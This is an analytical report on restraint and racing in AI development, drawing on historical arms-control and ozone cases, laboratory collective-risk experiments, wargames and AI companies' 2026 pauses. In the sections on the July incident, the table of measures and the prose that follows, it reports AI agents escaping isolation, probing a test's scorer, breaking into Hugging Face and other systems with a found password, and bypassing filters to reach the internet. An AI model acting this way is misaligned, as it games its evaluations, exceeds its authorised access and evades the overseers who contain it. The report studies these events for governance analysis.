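Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, these measurements showed that somebody was producing one of the banned gases again. Researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the protocol covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

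### How typical are these cases?

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people hold back valuable technologies more often than many assume. Her examples include human cloning, changes to the genes of future children, and nuclear power. American regulators also banned trials of vaccines against group A strep from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about half a million people a year. Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in more detail: nuclear power, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and trials in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers.

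These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever would be profitable. People often held back without a worldwide treaty, because of public opposition, regulation or professional ethics. But the cases do not show how common restraint is, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people were tempted to build. If AI Impacts found 50 cases of restraint, that would be 50% of 100 tempting technologies but only 1% of 5,000. The count of cases could also be too low, since technologies abandoned early may leave few records.

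Sceptics have a more serious objection, which is that most of Grace's examples were less tempting than they seem because the technologies offered little advantage over other states. A country that forgoes nuclear power pays more for electricity or burns more coal, but its neighbour's reactors do not threaten its independence. By contrast, several countries built nuclear weapons despite international pressure because no other weapon was nearly as powerful. Earlier attempts at control also failed. Catholic rulers censored the printing press but could not stop Protestant books, and British machine designs reached other countries despite export bans in the early nineteenth century. China did keep the secret of silk-making for centuries, but silk did not enable one state to conquer another.

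The objection explains why military rivals rarely hold back, but it doesn't explain everything in the historical record. The United States gave up biological weapons without knowing whether the Soviet Union would do the same, but it had a substitute and thought the weapons were of little use. Comparing the cases on these points is more informative than counting them.

| Case | Size of the prize | Shared danger | Verification | Substitute | Result |
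|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Very large | A future nuclear war | Intrusive inspections | None of similar power | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Large | A more destructive war | Tests visible from abroad | Atomic bombs | Both sides built it |
| Recombinant DNA | A few months of research | Uncertain, with researchers most exposed | Publication and colleagues | Safer experiments | Pause held |
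| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Disease could spread to the attacker | None | Nuclear weapons | Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Small | Skin cancer worldwide | Production reports and air samples | Other chemicals | Nearly complete phase-out |

In the two clearest successes, the prize was small and there was an acceptable substitute. Every case involved a shared danger, including the failures, so that cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed. Good verification helped protect the ozone layer, but the possibility of detecting tests did not persuade Truman to forgo the hydrogen bomb. Five cases are too few to separate these effects, especially since the small prizes and the substitutes occurred together.

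### Which resemblances to AI hold

AI most resembles the atomic bomb in the size of the expected rewards. Its developers expect enormous profits, and many strategists expect it to bring military dominance. Less general AI systems might partly replace superintelligence for governments that mainly want better medicine or faster growth, but they would not do so for a state that wants superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals.

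Losing control of superintelligent AI would endanger all countries, as ozone depletion did, but experts agree far less about the danger from AI. Molina and Rowland could describe the chemical reactions that destroy ozone, and other scientists could then measure how much had been lost. No comparable theory exists for loss of control of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that an AI accident is harder to prevent because the system is complex and can adapt. They also note that atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities before negotiations on international control of atomic energy began. People have seen AI agents break into computer systems, but they have not seen AI cause a disaster like those bombings.

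Verification is partly similar. Training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a small biological laboratory. But software is easy to copy, and the same chips can run ordinary commercial services. An inspector might also learn a company's methods, so the conflict between openness and security that defeated the Baruch Plan could return. (Several current proposals for AI borrow from arms control.)

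Zaidi and Dafoe point out two further differences. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI and already earn money from it. The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, but AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. This makes the later arms treaties a less hopeful precedent for AI. Cold War rivals could stop at rough equality and both feel safe, but two AI developers at equal capability might each still fear that the other was about to pull ahead. Other differences favour agreement. Today's great powers have more information about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on advanced AI, so they could make similar concessions at the same time.

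All of this history comes from races that people survived. If a race carried a 1% risk of extinction on each of 100 planets and a 90% risk on each of another 100, about 99 of the first group and 10 of the second would still have historians, and all of them would find that no race had ever ended in extinction. Near misses are more informative, but historians can count only the alarms that somebody handled correctly, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in September 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

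## Experiments and simulation exercises

Experimenters can repeat a situation with one condition changed, which historians cannot do with the negotiations of 1946. They do this on a small scale, by giving people money that they will all lose unless enough of them make a sacrifice. Other researchers have had people act as companies and governments in a race to build advanced AI.

### Groups facing a shared loss

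Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, designed an experiment that many others have since adapted. They put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, with no refunds. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

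A fair share of the target was €20 each. The table compares what a player could expect to keep with what the groups did.

| Risk of losing the rest | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Kept on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, a group did better on average by keeping its money, so missing the target was not a mistake. When it was 90%, the players were in a coordination game. A player should pay €20 if the other five each do, but cannot reach the target alone if they pay nothing. Game theory does not predict which of these results a group will get. Half of the groups reached the target. The others fell only slightly short, so they paid nearly the full amount and still faced the risk.

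The players could lose at most €40, and to avoid the risk of losing it they had to give up €20 for certain. The bottom row therefore does not mean that people would accept a 10% risk of extinction.

Inequality can make the burden less fair. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a later version of the game, in which players started with between €20 and €60. Those who had the least bore a disproportionate share of the effort.

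### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups almost always avoided a catastrophe if they knew the threshold that would trigger it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not change this, but when players were uncertain where the threshold lay, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

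In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how different amounts of uncertainty about a tipping point affect collective action. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the rules of the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each member of a ten-person group could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. In one version the group needed 150 chips, and in the others a computer drew the number at random from a range that the players knew.

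If players know that the threshold is 150 chips, falling one chip short can cost a player €15. If they know only that it lies between 140 and 160, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 5 percentage points. That chip is worth about €0.80 to its buyer, including the €0.05 that every chip pays, which is less than its €1 price. It is worth about €8 to the whole group.

| Chips needed | Value of another €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
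|---|---|---|
| 150 | Up to €15, if it completes the total | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | About €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | About €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | About €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | About €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The values in the middle column apply once the group's total is inside the range. Cooperation should fail when the range is wider than about 16 chips, and the results fit that prediction well.

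For AI, the corresponding threshold would be the level of capability at which people lose control. Nobody knows where it is, or whether there is a single level. Experts disagree over a far wider range than the one in which some of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups succeeded. If developers react as these players did, each may decide that one more step is unlikely to be fatal, and all will keep going. Finding out where the danger begins may therefore do more for cooperation than settling how many people a catastrophe would kill.

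AI is also harder than these games because a careful developer can't make up for a rival that builds a dangerous system. Generous players can offset selfish ones in the games because only the group's total counts.

### Warnings and promises

Better science might narrow the uncertainty while there is still time to act. To test whether this would help, Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people at an Australian university play a version of Milinski's game. Some groups knew that they needed $120, while the others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or to $108–132. Only the more precise warning increased cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent the catastrophe.

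At best, incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face resemble the vaguer warning, because they do not show how much more capable an AI agent must become before nobody can stop it.

Communication often helps players cooperate when the threshold is known. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others in which the software forced three poor players to pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. Once players could choose, the rich ones still paid much less. When everyone could announce how much they intended to pay, groups were far more likely to avoid the catastrophe, because the rich players offered to compensate and the poor players believed them. In another study, an intermediate target halfway through the game helped a little. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved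 results even in culturally mixed groups, but did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

None of these promises were binding. When the threshold was known, players' proposals for the group, their pledges and their payments were closely aligned. When it was unknown, pledges tended to be lower than proposals, and payments lower than pledges. This makes sense if the uncertainty turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Voluntary promises by AI developers may therefore be weakest when the threshold is unknown, as it is now.

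### Laboratory versions of the AI race

In 2020, Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues published an evolutionary model of an AI race, in which simulated developers copy whichever strategies have earned the most. Developers can take precautions, or skip them to move faster at the risk of a setback. When the race can be won soon, most developers tend to end up skipping precautions, sometimes even when everyone would be better off taking them. Under other conditions, everyone is better off when developers take more risks. This second result depends on society being able to recover from the setback.

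Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each participant ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 if the two were level.

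A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version. Choosing it in only half the rounds halved that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han expected participants to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured before the race, did not predict their choices either.

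The rules may partly explain the first result. If a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win. That choice carries a risk of 6.7% when the maximum risk is 60%, and 10% when it is 90%. A participant who makes it can expect about 103 points in the first case and 99 in the second, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and sharing the prize. The temptation to make one unsafe choice is therefore almost the same in both versions, although the maximum risks sound very different.

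In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the evidence that people copy a reckless rival is stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes them reckless. Among participants who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. When both had just played safe, the odds were about a quarter lower for each step a participant was ahead. But this second association was barely significant, lost its significance in one version of the analysis, and disappeared among participants who had just played unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance, and they warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

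They also built an evolutionary model of their own game. At a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy that always plays unsafe does best. At 60%, the best strategy starts unsafe and then copies the rival. At 90%, it starts safe and then copies the rival, so two such players stay safe for the whole race. The model fits the participants' choices best when a lot of random behaviour is added, so it offers a possible explanation of those choices but not strong evidence for it.

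The experiment's main limitation is that an accident takes away the reckless winner's earnings but does not harm the rival. The experiment therefore cannot test whether a shared catastrophe deters racers, or whether it cancels out of the decision as in Tan's model.

People may also compete for reasons that payoff tables leave out. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports on an auction that 1,395 people in Britain played against another person or an AI agent. Participants escalated against a competitor labelled human and held back against one described as an optimising machine. If this holds in larger contests, some of the pressure to race comes from wanting to beat particular people. But a short online auction is weak evidence about companies or states, whose leaders must justify their decisions to others.

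### RAND's crisis exercises

Role-playing exercises are more realistic for participants, but researchers have less control over what happens. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise an American president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asks for government support, claiming that it has already reached AGI.

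Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

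This supports Frelinger and Mueller's warning that belief in a decisive lead could itself drive a race. It does not prove that the belief caused the advice, since people who already favour confrontation may be more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. Predd and colleagues do not say in their summary how many participants took each side. Even with those numbers, the exercise could not show how often rivals cooperate, because all the participants were advising the same government.

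### Intelligence Rising

Participants play rivals in Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams usually represent the United States and China and two represent technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Teams divide their resources between AI research projects, take political actions and can keep both secret. A team that builds the most advanced AI in the game rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and earlier safety work affects the odds.

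Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, review 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

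Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources defected. In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader. Katzke and Futerman expected such attacks on theoretical grounds.

No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about the danger and had spent the game telling others how important safety was. But some games went better because the players paused development before anyone had reached AGI. They may have found restraint easier when no one was about to win.

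Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that rivals need to promise to respect each other's independence, whoever builds the most advanced AI first. Without this promise, even a careful project with a safe AI can look like a threat to another state's existence. The promise would be hard to enforce, since the winner might be strong enough to break it.

The rules encourage some of this behaviour. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Teams win by meeting set conditions, and the others cannot retaliate against a team that deploys on the last turn. Three of the designers also ran the games and wrote the review. They wrote it mostly from memory, with completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Their observations are useful for finding ways in which an agreement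 might fail, but are not a reliable estimate of how often real agreements would fail.

### Small stakes and players who survive

Participants in a laboratory race risk only a modest payment, and role-players who deploy an unsafe AI suffer no harm from it. This could bias the results in either direction. Fear of death might make a real government more careful than people playing for €40. But giving up €20 that an experimenter has just handed over is much easier than giving up a commercial lead or, as a government might see it, national security. Hurlstone and colleagues' participants were 24 years old on average and did not answer to shareholders, voters or generals. A success rate of five groups in ten is therefore weak evidence of how often AI developers would cooperate.

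Comparisons between two versions of the same game are more informative, because one condition changes while the stakes and the kind of participant stay roughly the same. They can show where a model's assumptions about behaviour hold. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups responded to uncertainty much as theory predicted, although only four of the ten groups cooperated successfully in a case where theory allowed all ten to do so. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants barely responded to a large increase in the maximum risk, but did respond to their rival's last move. A model that assumes competitors respond only to the size of the danger may therefore underestimate how quickly one competitor's recklessness spreads to others.

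An experiment that better resembled the AI race would let a single reckless participant lose everyone's money, and would hide from participants the point at which this happens. Experimenters could compare races in which participants can check on each other with those in which they cannot. The payments would still be small, but participants would share the danger, as they would in a race to superintelligence.

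## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's study tended to copy a reckless rival, but they were playing for small payments. AI developers have billions of dollars at stake, and since 2023 some of them have put in writing what they would do if their models became too dangerous. We can get some evidence of whether rivals push one another to cut back on safety, and whether others follow when one company shows restraint, from how well those promises lasted and what the companies did when their agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

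### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards its most capable models need. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

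These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but they would not stop standards from falling. Once one company has released a dangerous system, a second such system adds less to the total danger, so the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet. This resembles Tan's model, in which a danger that exists anyway does not affect a developer's decision. A company can also lower its standards as its most careless rival does, while staying slightly more protective than that rival.

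Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment did not mention rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

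Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive said it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

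The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading companies are so close together that Anthropic may rarely have such a lead. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

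Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pledge, which is the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety promises. There is less evidence that competition weakened the safety work itself. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and in October Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches. If his own estimate is roughly right, Anthropic gave up more of its lead in the months after it dropped the pledge than it has claimed to give up since.

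The resources that developers devote to safety are also hard to interpret. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. This is close to the 5% in Gan's model, but Gan's figure is a share of all computing power, including the power used to serve customers. A figure for one week cannot show whether competition has lowered the share. OpenAI's researchers recorded more time on safety work as the race sped up.

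### The July incident and the employees' letter

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test's scorer worked.

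In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: this incident, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

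Amodei thought a 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he wanted to slow down, because he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to study the far more capable models they then had.

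Some of his employees and competitors had already raised the subject of slowing down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

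The letter's signers wanted governments and companies to have a way to slow AI development later if the technology advanced faster than its developers could manage, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Because employees of four competing companies supported the letter, it is hard to explain as one company's commercial strategy. However, an employee gives up far less by signing a request to the US government than a company does by pausing development.

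### Six measures in four months

The table lists the main measures that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, or that journalists reported, after the July incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August measures. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Date | Measure | Reason or trigger | Length and claimed cost | What rivals did next |
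|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
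| 25 September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had got past internet restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards, at a "real competitive cost" | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November |
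| 30 November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence the same day |
| 30 November | Anthropic barred new frontier models from research on stronger ones | Time for people to study each new model | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Too early to tell |

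The break-ins at Anthropic happened because a testing partner had mistakenly left internet access on, which let the models reach real computers. One model, working on an unsolvable task, found a stored password and used it to take control of somebody else's system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

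Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Associated Press linked it to incidents during the summer in which agents probed US government websites. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's own report traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Standard also linked the pause to an internal model that gained unauthorised internet access. If OpenAI's date is right, the agent escaped 23 days after the company restarted its largest planned training run, so the fixes it made in August were not enough.

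Both companies mostly slowed down after trouble with their own models. None of these measures directly copied a rival's pause, and the rivals kept releasing models. A model released a few days after a competitor's pause has been in preparation for months, so the release dates show that the pauses did not stop the race, but not that anyone sped up to take advantage of them.

### What the November delay amounts to

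Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data, before developers refine its behaviour. Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and said it would extend the delay if its safeguards were not good enough by January (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*).

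The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime and the company can train a better model when it does start. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic follows the 14-day rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, he expects the rule to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

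Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown, and his estimates depend on judgements about how fast AI will improve itself. Still, there is a convincing reason for the small effect, which is that delaying one stage of development slows progress only to the extent that the other stages cannot make up for it. Moving more than 100 people from capability research to safety might be the larger sacrifice, though nobody has estimated its effect.

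Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was refining the results, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

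There is some independent reason to believe that Anthropic moved the date. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company had already said that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal action. Tech Trenches accepts this but argues, less flatteringly, that before the shares were on sale the delay was a risk the company had to disclose, and afterwards it became evidence of leadership on safety.

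### Does restraint spread?

Amodei's "race to the top" is a theory of how competition could lead AI companies to adopt responsible practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies, he writes, almost always became more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the chief executive of the company that benefits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

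The best example so far is Anthropic's commitment on 12 September to give independent experts, such as those at METR, roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Within three weeks, six companies had signed the White House accord, which, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps. Zvi calls the two commitments excellent but thinks neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

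Restraint probably spreads more easily when it does not slow a company down. Evaluators can work while training continues, so a company can admit them without falling behind. In its statement the same day as Anthropic's training delay, OpenAI asked for common standards but did not announce a similar delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power, but that developers need to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted shared rules so that more careful companies would not be "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

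OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In a coordination game, that uncertainty alone can keep both sides racing. OpenAI offered to publish perplexity, one of its measures of progress, which records how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison difficult, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

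Google had planned to release a flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but dropped it. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon, which Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) described as a new attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic's *Gemini 4* (2026) attributes the earlier delay to disappointing results in coding, which means it was not a safety pause. The article also quotes the new head of Google DeepMind as wanting to release Gemini 4 as fast as possible. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan website Freedom Bunker, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

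Google still took some precautions despite its hurry. It first offered Argon to selected cybersecurity partners and took part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release. A company that is behind can therefore move quickly and still take some care, although outsiders can't tell how much testing it skipped.

Other developers' responses were mixed. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but had also said that Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had released Grok 4.6 in August, publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay. In China, DeepSeek released an experimental model three days after OpenAI announced its August pause, according to Bloomberg, and Xiaomi released a new series in September. Several competitors therefore kept releasing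 models in August and September, but it is unclear from the releases alone whether they cut safety work to do so.

### Concern, profit and the charge of regulatory capture

The executives may believe what they say about the danger even though they continue to build AI. One reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone. This is the "saviour premium" from Tan's model. It fits Anthropic's position fairly well, but it also fits a company that has persuaded itself that its own success is good for the world.

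Commercial interest can explain some of the restraint too. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to make it harder for thieves to steal its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Securing the weights helps keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals and foreign governments, but it also protects some of the company's most valuable property. OpenAI had a business reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers do not want agents that exceed their instructions and break into other people's computers. Precautions that also protect revenue are weak evidence of what a company would sacrifice to reduce a risk of extinction.

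Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history, UA.News reports. Eleven days later, when Amodei published his second essay, they rose by more than 10% during trading, according to The Business Times. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, but it is impossible to tell from the price whether they welcomed, ignored or disliked it. The shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, and index funds had to buy them that day because the stock was joining the MSCI indexes.

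Anthropic's prospectus shows how much the company depends on keeping up. Wang and Soni quote it as describing a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for pacing. OpenAI halved the price of two of its models on the same day, according to Clubic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the prospectus as saying that slowing the frontier has to be an industry-wide effort, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI increasingly builds its own successors. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

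Critics go further and accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes its industry's rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this charge in 2025. After the November essay, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argued that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers would let established companies "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, according to UA.News, whereas AI companies are arguing about regulation in public.

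The charge is worth taking seriously because rich companies can more easily bear rules with high fixed costs. But the laws that Amodei proposes would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, and his waiting period would fall hardest on whichever company had just built the most capable model. Proposing such a wait would make more sense for a company that expected to be overtaken than for one trying to protect a lead, and OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic earlier that month.

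### Incidents as a brake

Three of the six measures in the table followed incidents in which a company's own agents had reached systems they were supposed to stay out of. OpenAI announced its August pause about four weeks after tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. In September it acted within five days. These responses are some evidence against Tan's claim that warning shots will not deter competitors. But the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's work, and the company began to roll out GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the pause.

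The timing makes it likely that the incidents caused those three pauses, especially as OpenAI connected its own pauses to what its agents had done. The cause of the November delay is less clear. Amodei denied that an incident had prompted it, yet he had used the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier to argue that every developer should slow down. In the same period, AI began to speed up its own development, Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. Any of these could have influenced the decision, and no similar company went through that autumn without them for comparison.

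Developers can also decide to wait without an incident. Anthropic began to hold back Mythos five months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the delay was longer than that from any later measure whose length is known. However, the companies that released models after their rivals' pauses had read about the same incidents, so reading about another company's accident seems to have restrained developers less than having to deal with their own.

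A developer can stop after an accident only if it notices that something has gone wrong. According to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to the shared message board. The company discovered this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

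## How governments have behaved, and what publics want

A company that pauses on its own loses ground to its rivals, but a government can make every developer in its country pause together. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has done this. Both say people must stay in control of AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Their other AI policies mostly concern who leads in the technology.

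### American policy: stay ahead

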